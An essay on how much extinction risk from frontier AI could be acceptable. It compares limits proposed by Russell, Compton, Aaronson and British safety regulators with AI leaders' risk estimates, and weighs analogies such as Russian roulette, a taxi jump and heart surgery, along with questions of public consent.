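Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, proposed a limit on December 2, 2025, in pretrial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk, he answered that the danger should be no greater than the "background risk" people already face from asteroids and similar hazards. He said humanity would accept a level "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" as reasonable, and that nothing AI executives were saying suggested the risk was anywhere near that low. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange.

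Russell's figure did not become part of the trial. The Decoder reported that OpenAI tried to block his testimony as "dystopian", although Sam Altman had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Russell. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that on April 30, 2026, the judge told the lawyers Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe in front of the jury.

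The numbers support the asteroid comparison. Kent's paper cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and such an impact could plausibly wipe out humanity. Russell's limit therefore means that a new technology should add no more extinction risk than nature already poses.

Kent calls this kind of rule an "asteroid test" and thinks it is too lenient. He asks why one distressing risk should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for arguing that far more die of natural causes. A critic could instead argue that Russell's benchmark is unusually low, since nuclear war is a much likelier catastrophe than an asteroid impact and the world carries on under that threat. But most people want to reduce the danger of nuclear war, so it would be an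 odd standard for new products. Russell's limit corresponds to 80 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people, which is roughly what people tolerate from a well-run industry.

The best-known historical limit comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer took this concern to Arthur Compton, director of the project's Chicago laboratory. In 1959 *The American Weekly* published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of what Compton had told her about it.

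People quote the number from Buck's article in incompatible ways. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, says Compton put the odds at slightly less than "one in three million", and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats that version. A speaker in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives 3 in 10 million. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces Buck's paragraph, which says "three in one million". Buck wrote that Compton said he would not proceed if the chances were higher than approximately that, and that the project continued because the calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million is 1 in 333,000, nine times as likely as 1 in 3 million, so writers who use the inverted version make Compton sound much more cautious than Buck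 did.

Compton's number is worthless as an estimate of the actual danger. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in reply to a later article that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The physicists' 1946 technical report contains no probability. When Kent asked in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

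Compton's figure of about 3 in a million is still informative as a limit on acceptable risk. Kent infers that Compton probably did state it, because he never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with everyone's life. If so, a senior scientist thought this was the most anyone could risk to get the atomic bomb during a world war. Buck also quotes him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which suggests he did not consider his limit reckless. With today's population, a risk of 3 in a million corresponds to 24,000 expected deaths.

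Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark told The Guardian that his own calculation gave a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The proposal does not set a maximum acceptable probability. Bethe and his colleagues could rule out ignition using physics they already understood, but no comparable theory exists for how a superintelligence would behave. A company's Compton constant would therefore largely reflect its own assumptions.

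The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the most permissive limit in 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he writes that the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept, if the reward were answers to the deepest questions people have asked, "might be as high as 0.02". He calls this limit his *Faust parameter*, after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. Häggström uses the term for the extinction probability a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, which is now its usual sense.

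Readers often confuse this limit, the risk Aaronson would accept, with his estimate of the actual risk, partly because both are about 2 percent. The estimate is his probability that the generative AI race will play a central causal role in human extinction. He has joked that he got it by taking the geometric mean of what his pessimistic friends think sane, about 50 percent, and what everyone else thinks sane, about 0.1 percent, which gives about 2.2 percent. Since the two numbers are about equal, the risk he expects is only just within his limit, and anyone who shares that limit but believes Hubinger's higher estimate should want to stop.

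Aaronson defends accepting a 2 percent risk by arguing that the world is dangerous without AI. He already put the probability of existential catastrophe this century well above 2 percent, from nuclear war, climate change or ecological collapse, and he thinks AI is at least as likely to be central to saving humanity as to ending it. This is a serious argument for humanity to take some risk. However, a Faust parameter measures only one person's tolerance for it. Aaronson may be willing to accept a 2 percent chance of dying for the answers to great questions, but across 8 billion people that is 160 million expected deaths, and nearly everyone exposed to the risk has never heard of his bargain.

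Häggström declines to give his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits. He proposes that developers should have to show convincingly, before they deploy a model, that the risk is small. In 2002, Kent made the related suggestion that people agree on an acceptable level of risk before a physics experiment and have experts with no stake in it argue over whether the experiment meets that level. The AI companies' own safety rules mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how likely it is to kill people.

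### What people say they would accept

In 2025 researchers in Australia surveyed 933 people, and 94 percent said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) puts that industry's risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, with about 150 deaths a year.

A risk per flight needs converting before it can go next to a yearly one. Someone who faces a 1 percent risk of death each year is running the risk of 300,000 flights, or more than 800 a day. Alternatively, an extinction risk that produced the same 150 expected deaths a year as the airlines would be

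150 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 53 million a year.

Russell's limit, which he derived from asteroid risk, is within a factor of two of this figure. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that his limit is not an outlier. Noetel's multiple of 4,000 is much smaller than the gap between 1 in 53 million and 1 in 100 because it is based on forecasters' estimates of a 2 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, while the larger gap is based on a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade.

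The 94 percent is not strong evidence of a firm limit. Respondents give up nothing by saying that AI should be as safe as flying, few people know how safe flying is, and some were probably thinking about chatbots that give bad advice. The survey's other questions are more informative because they involved trade-offs. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. For that bargain, the median Australian's Faust parameter is about 1 percent or lower, and at least half of the sample would reject Aaronson's 2 percent. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority would accept even a 50-year delay.

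These answers are to hypothetical questions and come from one rich country. People often say they want more safety than they are willing to pay for. Still, if half the public refuses a 1 percent risk even when the benefits are guaranteed, a company can't assume it has the public's permission to take a 10 percent risk.

### How regulators limit industrial risk

British regulators have decades of experience in deciding how much risk an organisation may impose on the public. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its first document on the tolerability of nuclear risks in 1988 and a general framework for all hazards in 2001. That framework is still in use, and in June 2025 HSE said it was moving the text to new web pages with "no intent to change the principles".

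The framework divides risks into three regions. HSE regards a risk of death below about 1 in a million a year for any individual as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for more precautions. It regards an activity as unacceptable if the risk is above an upper limit. Between these limits, people may tolerate the risk for the benefits, so long as the operator has assessed it properly and keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable.

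HSE sets an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk of death for members of the public endangered "in the wider interest of society". The figure comes from its work on nuclear power stations. The limit for workers, who are paid and can leave, is 1 in 1,000 a year.

The public limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, is the easiest to apply to AI because it requires no extrapolation. It caps one person's chance of dying, and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction is a 1 percent yearly risk to every person, about 100 times the limit. If anything, the comparison is too lenient on AI, because HSE never meant the limit to cover an activity that endangers everyone. A 1 in 10,000 yearly risk to all 8 billion people would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year, and HSE says explicitly that a risk can be low for each individual and still be unacceptable in total.

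Regulators therefore also set limits that require a single event to be rarer the more harm it would do. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has targets that apply this principle on a small scale. A fault that starts more often than once in 1,000 years may expose a person outside the site to up to 1 millisievert of radiation. The maximum rises to 10 millisieverts for faults that start between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years.

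For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE proposes that a single major industrial site should not have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. To extend this to other death tolls, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a manual for inspectors of major chemical sites that the agency has since withdrawn, assumes a line with a slope of −1 on a graph of frequency against deaths. With logarithmic scales, that means ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer:

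maximum frequency = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N a year, where N is the number of deaths.

An accident that kills 500 people may happen at most once in 50,000 years, and one that kills 5,000 at most once in 500,000. For an accident that kills 8 billion people, the formula gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. The manual sets the broadly acceptable level a hundred times lower.

A slope of −1 holds expected deaths constant at 0.01 a year and gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together, so it is not an especially cautious choice. A steeper line would add that weight, but the manual mentions research that cast doubt on doing so.

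Kent used the same method from a stricter starting point. British policy on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below 1 in a million a year for the people most exposed, in events that would typically kill fewer than ten. If the most anyone should accept is a 1 in a million risk per year of killing about five people, the equivalent limit for killing the world's population is around 10^−15 a year, or 1 in a million billion. Kent argued that the limit should be well below that. He got 10^−22 when he added the lives of future generations, a step he acknowledged is controversial, assuming that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years.

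Using a rule for chemical plants in this way stretches it far beyond its purpose. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times as many as 50. HSE derived the 50-death criterion from a single cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. It says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam. The criterion is also not a strict legal limit. HSE calls its limits guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense", and according to the inspectors' manual, the policy was not to enforce reductions for risks that were purely societal.

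Nobody can measure a risk of 1 in 800 billion. The universe is only about 14 billion years old. At that level, the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis is far greater than the risk being estimated. In practice, the only way to meet such a limit is to understand the mechanism well enough to rule it out, as Bethe did with the burning atmosphere. Nobody understands AI systems that well, so the extrapolated limit, taken literally, would forbid frontier AI at almost any honest estimate of the risk. It would also forbid many other activities.

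However, one difference between a chemical accident and extinction is a reason for a stricter limit than the extrapolation gives. After an explosion at Canvey Island, survivors could have treated the injured, held an inquiry and improved the rules. Regulators rely on learning from accidents, which would be impossible after extinction.

### How large the gaps are

The table sets each limit against two estimates, 10 percent and 25 percent over ten years, treating both as probabilities of extinction. It compares yearly limits with the yearly risk and one-off limits with the ten-year total.

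| Limit | Maximum probability | Expected deaths at the limit | 10% over ten years exceeds it by | 25% over ten years exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2%, once | 160 million in total | 5 times | 12.5 times |
| HSE, for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 800,000 a year | 100 times | 280 times |
| Compton, in Buck's account | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 in total | 33,000 times | 83,000 times |
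| Same expected deaths as airlines | 1 in 53 million a year | 150 a year | 560,000 times | 1.5 million times |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year | 1 million times | 2.8 million times |
| HSE accident limit, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion a year | 0.01 a year | 8 billion times | 23 billion times |
| Kent, without future generations | 1 in a million billion a year | 0.000008 a year | 10 trillion times | 28 trillion times |

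The bottom two rows depend on extrapolations that few people would defend as exact, but a critic of AI companies needs only the second row. It applies an official limit to individuals, as intended, and makes no adjustment for the fact that everyone would die together. Even then, frontier AI could meet the limit only if Hubinger's estimate were at least 100 times too high.

The estimates are very unreliable, but a person would have to discount them heavily to bring the risk within the proposed limits. The HSE limit of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 0.1 percent over a decade. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that AI cannot cause extinction and gives a 1 percent chance that Hubinger's 10 percent is correct. Her overall estimate is 0.01 × 10 percent, or 0.1 percent, which is right at the HSE limit. To meet Russell's limit, she would have to give Hubinger's figure a chance of about 1 in a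 million.

Opinions about p(doom) are not risk assessments and should not be compared with a regulator's limit as if they were. But this objection doesn't help a company much, because under the HSE framework people tolerate a risk on the understanding that somebody has assessed it from the best available evidence or, where evidence is lacking, the best scientific advice. A chemical company that told inspectors its risk was unknowable would not get permission to operate on those grounds.

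However, the leaders' figures describe the risk from AI as a whole. A single company's share is smaller, and the risk it adds could be close to zero if its rivals would cause the same disaster anyway.

### Whether larger benefits justify a larger risk

Defenders of AI development have a better objection: these limits come from activities with modest benefits. Advanced AI might cure most diseases and make the whole world rich, so it seems unreasonable to hold it to the same standard as a chemical plant that makes chlorine. Kent called a similar complaint about his limits for physics experiments partially fair. No risk is worth taking without some benefit, so anyone who counts only the deaths will always choose caution.

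Regulators considered the benefits when they set these limits. HSE's limit for the public applies specifically to risks that serve the wider interest of society, and HSE worked it out for nuclear power. The agency also notes that electricity kills about one person in a million each year and saves many more by providing light, heat and life support. Operators can cite benefits to justify risks in the middle region, but HSE regards risks in the top region, above the limit, as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits".

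The ceiling on risk has a moral basis. HSE distinguishes a *utility-based* criterion, which weighs costs against benefits, from an *equity-based* one, which is based on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so HSE applies the equity criterion at the top of the scale and the utility criterion lower down. Anyone who thinks AI's benefits justify a 10 percent risk has to reject that ceiling or argue for an exception.

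The limits for large accidents also concern events far smaller than extinction, such as the 50-death accident HSE considered. If AI's benefits were a million times those of a chemical plant and the extrapolated limit were raised in proportion, it would still be only 1 in 800,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate would be more than 8,000 times higher.

Kent offers a way to consider the benefits without putting a price on them. He asks whether the government would have approved the RHIC collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, the expected number of deaths at the upper bound on risk that one team described as safe. He thinks it obviously would not, whatever the value of the physics. If people are *risk averse*, meaning that they consider a gamble with lives at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number, they should reject the gamble too. The equivalent question for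 a 10 percent extinction risk is whether any government would license AI if it were certain to kill 800 million people.

This test is less decisive than it looks. Many people would prefer a 90 percent chance that nobody dies, and a 10 percent chance that everyone does, to 800 million certain deaths. They need not be confused, because the gamble spreads the danger equally and will probably turn out well. The leader of the collider safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" even to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. Häggström's doubt is milder. He calculates that a one in a million extinction risk means 8,000 expected deaths, but he won't declare such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Someone who believes the risk is 10 percent can't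 appeal to that disagreement, because 10 percent is not a tiny probability.

The best remaining argument for building frontier AI is that it deserves an exception. HSE allows an activity in the unacceptable region to continue if there are "exceptional reasons" for it, and notes that what people tolerate may differ in peace and war. A technology that could end most disease would be a stronger candidate for an exception than anything HSE had in mind in 2001. The ordinary risk of death is also large enough, at 1 in 100 a year, that an AI that cut it sharply could in principle remove more risk for each person than it added, and economists can calculate the break-even point.

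Even then, the exception would have to cover only the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. If waiting ten years would bring most of the same cures at a tenth of the risk, as in the choice put to the Australians, then the cures can justify only the lower risk. The exception would also have to be granted by someone other than the company creating the risk. At Canvey Island, Parliament discussed the reports on the danger, and ministers judged the installations just tolerable after improvements. An AI company that keeps building despite believing the extinction risk is 10 percent is making that decision itself.

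## Test the comparison with Russian roulette

In Russian roulette, a player loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a head and pulls the trigger. Critics have long said that AI companies are doing something similar to the whole world. AI does offer enormous benefits that roulette doesn't, as defenders usually reply, but nobody may fire a gun at a stranger just because the stranger would come out ahead on average. Much depends on who agreed to the risk, and on whether 8 billion people could ever agree to one.

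### Who makes the comparison

An early example is *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, a 2023 Nautilus essay by Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Taken literally, the title means that building superintelligence is more likely to end in disaster than a round of roulette, where the chance is one in six.

Stuart Russell, who proposed the limit of 1 in 100 million a year, uses the comparison to make a moral accusation. He said on the Diary of a CEO podcast in late 2025 that AI executives were "playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without our permission", according to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that for governments to let private entities "essentially play Russian roulette" with everyone on Earth is "a total dereliction of duty", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race'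 risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

Russell could be right about governments even if every executive had a good excuse, and he suggests one that a lone roulette player would not have. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his belief that each chief executive wants to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and investors would replace the chief executive.

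Jacob Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives", which spread in September 2026, is looser than the comparison with Russian roulette. A gamble can have any odds and any prize, so Coxon committed himself to less than Russell did. Chivers (2026) used the phrase in a headline, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, quotes Coxon but disagrees with him about the danger. Franzen is more worried that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others.

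### What makes it wrong to aim the gun at someone else

Someone who plays Russian roulette alone risks his own life. Others may think him a fool, but few would say he has violated their rights. If he aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he does something terrible even if the chamber is empty. Five features help explain why: the chance of death is high, the stranger has not agreed, the shooter gains only a thrill, he would lose nothing by putting the gun down, and every further round adds to the danger.

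Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a 16.7 percent chance of death. That is within Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate of extinction risk, as reported by Axios, and Amodei's 10 to 25 percent estimate for catastrophe. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says company heads give a 10, 20, 25 or even 50 percent chance that everyone goes extinct, though several of their figures were for a wider range of catastrophes.

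Critics of the companies don't have to show that the risk is as high as the one in six of Russian roulette. A revolver with nine chambers would still fit Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent, and nobody would let a stranger fire it at them. Fortune (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. At some point, though, the odds become too small to matter. Häggström says he would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10^−30 chance of killing him, because he runs a far larger risk whenever he crosses a street. Critics therefore have to show that the risk from AI is well above the risks people impose on each other every day.

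A Russian roulette player also knows the odds, whereas nobody knows them for AI. That uncertainty doesn't excuse imposing the risk on others if waiting could reduce it, though some people treat it as a defence. Suppose a man finds a revolver that he can't open, guesses that there is a one-in-six chance it will fire, and pulls the trigger with the barrel against a stranger's head. He is still at fault, because he could have waited until he found out whether it was loaded.

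The comparison holds on consent, because AI companies have not asked the public for permission. One difference is that the builders are also risking their own lives and their families' lives. That is a reason to think they mean well, but the public still has a complaint, just as a drunk driver's passengers and nearby pedestrians do even though he is risking his own life too.

**Trivial gain.** The comparison fails here because roulette produces nothing of value, while advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people a year. Suppose the target has cancer and the shooter will cure it if the gun doesn't fire. Some patients would accept those odds and others would refuse, so the shooter would still need the patient's consent.

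**A harmless alternative.** Putting down a revolver harms no one. Stopping AI development could mean that people die of illnesses it would have cured, so the AI case lacks this feature too, at least if the only choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it. If the companies could go more slowly, or build narrower systems that do much of the medical work, holding back would sacrifice only the benefits that those options delay or fail to provide.

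If the player spins the cylinder before each round, the target's chance of surviving falls below half after four rounds, to 48 percent. InternetUA's *Гра в рулетку з суперінтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian article whose title means "A game of roulette with superintelligence", applies the comparison to every AI update. But the rounds of AI development are not identical, and what people fear from increasingly capable models is closer to a game in which the player doesn't spin again. In that game, the danger grows with each click, from one in six to one in five to one in four, because fewer empty chambers remain.

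Sceptics can draw the opposite lesson from the clicks. Someone who at first thinks the gun is equally likely to be loaded or empty, and then hears ten clicks with a spin before each, should lower the chance that it is loaded to 14 percent. By the same logic, every model released without disaster is evidence against the danger. But the calculation assumes that the player fires the same gun each time, and a much more capable model is arguably a different gun.

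### The taxi and the rising bridge

Häggström's comparison includes a small gain. A passenger and his two closest relatives are in the back of a taxi when the bridge ahead begins to rise. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

Any sane passenger would refuse, without needing a theory of rights. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of death means an expected loss of 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years, or 146 days, which is far more than the five minutes gained.

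In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compared the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release it. He names three differences: nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new model, the stakes are much larger on both sides, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three strengthen Altman's duty to hold back.

Häggström is clearly right about consent, and the unknown probability is at least a reason to find out more before going ahead. The larger stakes support his case less clearly. For any one person, the worst outcome in both cases is death, while the possible gain from AI is far greater, since ten extra years of life is about a million times as long as five minutes. He could reply that killing everyone is worse than 8 billion separate deaths because it also prevents all future generations. But he says in the same paper that he has come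 to regard arguments about future generations as "an impractical detour".

The case is more useful if jumping offers a gain worth taking a risk for. Suppose one of the relatives is having a heart attack and the only hospital is across the canal. Jumping may now be the best choice for her. But if the other relative refuses, an expected-value calculation can't settle what the driver should do, because the car can't both jump and wait. AI raises the same problem, since people who would accept the risk and people who refuse it are all subject to the same decision.

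### Bostrom's heart patient

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book helped bring the danger of superintelligence to wide attention, thinks the roulette comparison is misplaced. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he cites Hunt and Yampolskiy, and Russell, as examples of people who use it. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death during the operation, but if it succeeds, he gains many years of better health.

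The surgery comparison is a strong reply to anyone who thinks refusing the gamble makes people safe. Someone who turns down heart surgery still has heart disease, and humanity without superintelligence still has cancer, old age and the threat of war. Bostrom calculates that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting if we count only the interests of people alive now. The comparison doesn't mean we should hurry, since a patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon.

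| Feature | Roulette aimed at a stranger | Taxi and bridge | Heart surgery | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 16.7% a round | 1% | Doctors can estimate it from past operations | Unknown; Hubinger says over 10% in a decade |
| Consent | None | The driver asks | The patient decides | Companies have not asked the public |
| Possible gain | A thrill | Five minutes | Years of better health | Cures, wealth and longer lives |
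| Cost of refusing | None | Five minutes | Probably death within months | Benefits come later or never |
| Repetition | Every round adds risk | One jump | Usually one operation | Every more capable model may add risk |
| People at risk | The target | Everyone in the car, including the driver | The patient | Everyone, including the builders |

Consent makes surgery acceptable, and the world's 8 billion people never agreed to the risk from AI. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably save his life. Medicine makes an exception for an unconscious patient who would die before anyone could ask him, but the world's population can be asked. Half of the Australians surveyed in 2025 refused even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe.

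Bostrom's single patient also stands for people with very different prospects. The patient has months to live, while Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He accepts that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable, and he adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour moving faster. That is a serious moral argument, because a healthy person who insists on waiting may be denying a dying person their only chance. But doctors may not impose risks on healthy people without their consent in order to help the sick. A surgeon may take a kidney only from a willing donor, even if an unwilling one would very probably survive and someone else would otherwise die.

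Bostrom responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by writing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is true of each person now alive, but humanity could continue without them, as it has after every previous generation. Bostrom sets this difference aside by counting only the interests of existing people, so the surgery comparison is much weaker for anyone who also cares whether there are people in the future.

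A heart surgeon has also usually done the operation before, under a licence that somebody else can take away, whereas nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. A closer medical comparison might be a company that believes it has a cure for heart disease and puts it in the world's water supply, while estimating a 10 percent chance that the cure will kill everyone. The disease is real and the cure may well work, but few people would call this medicine when nobody can opt out.

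Bostrom could accept all of this. He analyses which choice would serve people's interests and writes that this does not by itself imply any policy. His comparison is about whether humanity should want the operation, and it leaves open whether OpenAI or Anthropic may perform it.

### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

If the gun clicks on an empty chamber, the sleeping stranger wakes up unharmed and may never learn what happened. Most people think the shooter wronged him anyway, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how. Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the problem in her essay *Imposing Risks*. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she used the name *Risk Thesis* for the claim that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and she was not convinced by it. One difficulty is that lighting a gas stove slightly raises the chance that an explosion will kill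 the neighbours, and no one thinks the cook needs their permission.

Thomson's doubts would help an AI company only if it were lucky. If only actual harm violates a right, and superintelligence turns out well, the company will have violated nobody's right to life, but it can't know in advance that things will turn out well. One can also reject the Risk Thesis and still condemn the shooter, because an act can be reckless, and wrong for that reason, without violating anyone's rights.

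Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher of his time, seems to offer little support on this question to companies that want governments to leave them alone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation, and saw no easy place to draw the line. One approach he considered was to let people take risks with others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. This works tolerably well for car accidents, where an insurer can pay the victim. But after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid, and Nozick recognised that such a rule in effect forbids injuries that nobody can compensate.

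A company could try paying everyone in advance instead. Paying 8 billion people even $1,000 each would cost $8 trillion, four times the $2 trillion that Axios reported Anthropic might be worth when it sells shares. Most people would want far more than $1,000 to accept a 10 percent chance of dying. And a company that paid them without asking would still be forcing the risk on them, at a price it had chosen.

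Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If society bars someone with epilepsy from driving, it takes away an ordinary part of life to keep others safe, and it should make up for the disadvantage. He designed this principle to exclude anyone who plays Russian roulette on unwilling people or uses an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, because these are not things that almost everyone does. Training a frontier model isn't either, so by Nozick's reasoning a government that banned it would probably owe the companies nothing, though people barred from ordinary uses of AI might have a claim.

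### Why individual consent gives everyone a veto

Under the rule of *informed consent*, doctors explain the risks and the patient can say no. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Altman would act immorally by risking Häggström's life without such consent. He then gives a reason, taken from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, to doubt that the rule can extend to large engineering projects. If every affected person may refuse, any one of them can stop the project. If the project can go ahead over their objections, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

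Among 8 billion people, a veto is certain in practice. Suppose each person has only a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, independently of the others. The probability that nobody objects is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.03 percent,

or about 1 in 3,000. No proposal of any kind has ever had so little opposition. Häggström concludes that a universal veto would have halted the technological progress that made the world rich.

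A veto also favours the status quo. A woman dying of cancer could complain that nobody asked for her consent before pausing the research that might have cured her. The usual answer is that people need permission to put others in danger, but not to leave them as they are. That answer works for a company that decides to stop, but less well for a government that makes everyone else stop, because it is preventing others from helping her.

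Making the consent informed is no easier. A surgeon can tell a patient roughly how often people die during an operation, but nobody can tell a voter whether the risk from superintelligence is 1 percent or 20 percent, and the people best placed to know disagree. Consent still matters, but agreeing to an unknown risk carries less weight than a patient's consent to a known one.

### What collective consent could be

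Häggström rejects the individual veto but says the companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would take elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters who know enough to judge it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. He adds that the argument for public consent does not depend on the risk of extinction, because AI that worked as its makers hope would still transform work and most of the rest of society.

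The best-known attempt to make public agreement a condition came on October 22, 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The 2023 statement that Altman and Amodei signed contained no demand this specific.

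Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Meghan, Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 names, including five Nobel laureates, and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. This mix suggests that concern about superintelligence isn't confined to one political side, but it can't show what the public as a whole would accept, because the signatories were self-selected.

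The two conditions deal with different objections to the gamble, so neither could replace the other. Scientific consensus would reduce the danger, and public buy-in would supply the agreement that the roulette player never seeks. Since the signatories require both, the public would be deciding on a project that most scientists already considered safe, rather than on a 10 percent chance of extinction. Even if experts agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still decline to live with it.

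The organisers left open how strong the buy-in must be, who would measure it and which public they meant. A bare majority seems too little for an irreversible decision, and many countries require more than that to amend their constitutions. Companies also can't count their customers as supporters, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has not agreed to superintelligence.

On the evidence so far, the buy-in doesn't exist, at least in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) says superintelligence "sorely lacks" buy-in. The claim rests on the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults in which about three-quarters wanted strong regulation. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex,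 2025) reports that 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

The institute was campaigning for a ban when it ran the poll, and the wording probably favored its side. Few people will say they are against proof of safety, and "unregulated" makes the status quo sound worse than "under current law" would. Even so, a company claiming public support would have to account for a very large gap.

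A more basic limitation of a national vote is that even a unanimous American electorate could not consent for the roughly 96 percent of the world's people who live elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which an executive council would enforce a halt. The council's first members would be the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of humanity. The paper defends this membership by pointing to where the power lies. Two governments might be enough for a halt, which later governments could lift, but they would be a much weaker basis for approving a gamble with everyone's lives.

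Governments have so far settled for voluntary promises from AI companies. InternetUA reports that on September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a White House agreement on superintelligence. The companies promised stronger internal controls, independent checks and outside audits. The agreement has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. An elected president's involvement gives it some public legitimacy, but his signing voluntary safety rules does not mean the public has agreed to accept the remaining risk.

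### Risks that societies impose without asking everyone

No country gets every resident's permission before it opens a motorway or licenses a power station, even though some people die as a result. Defenders of the companies can fairly ask why AI should need more. This rules out requiring consent from all 8 billion people, but it doesn't yet justify building frontier AI, because motorways are acceptable for reasons that may not apply to AI.

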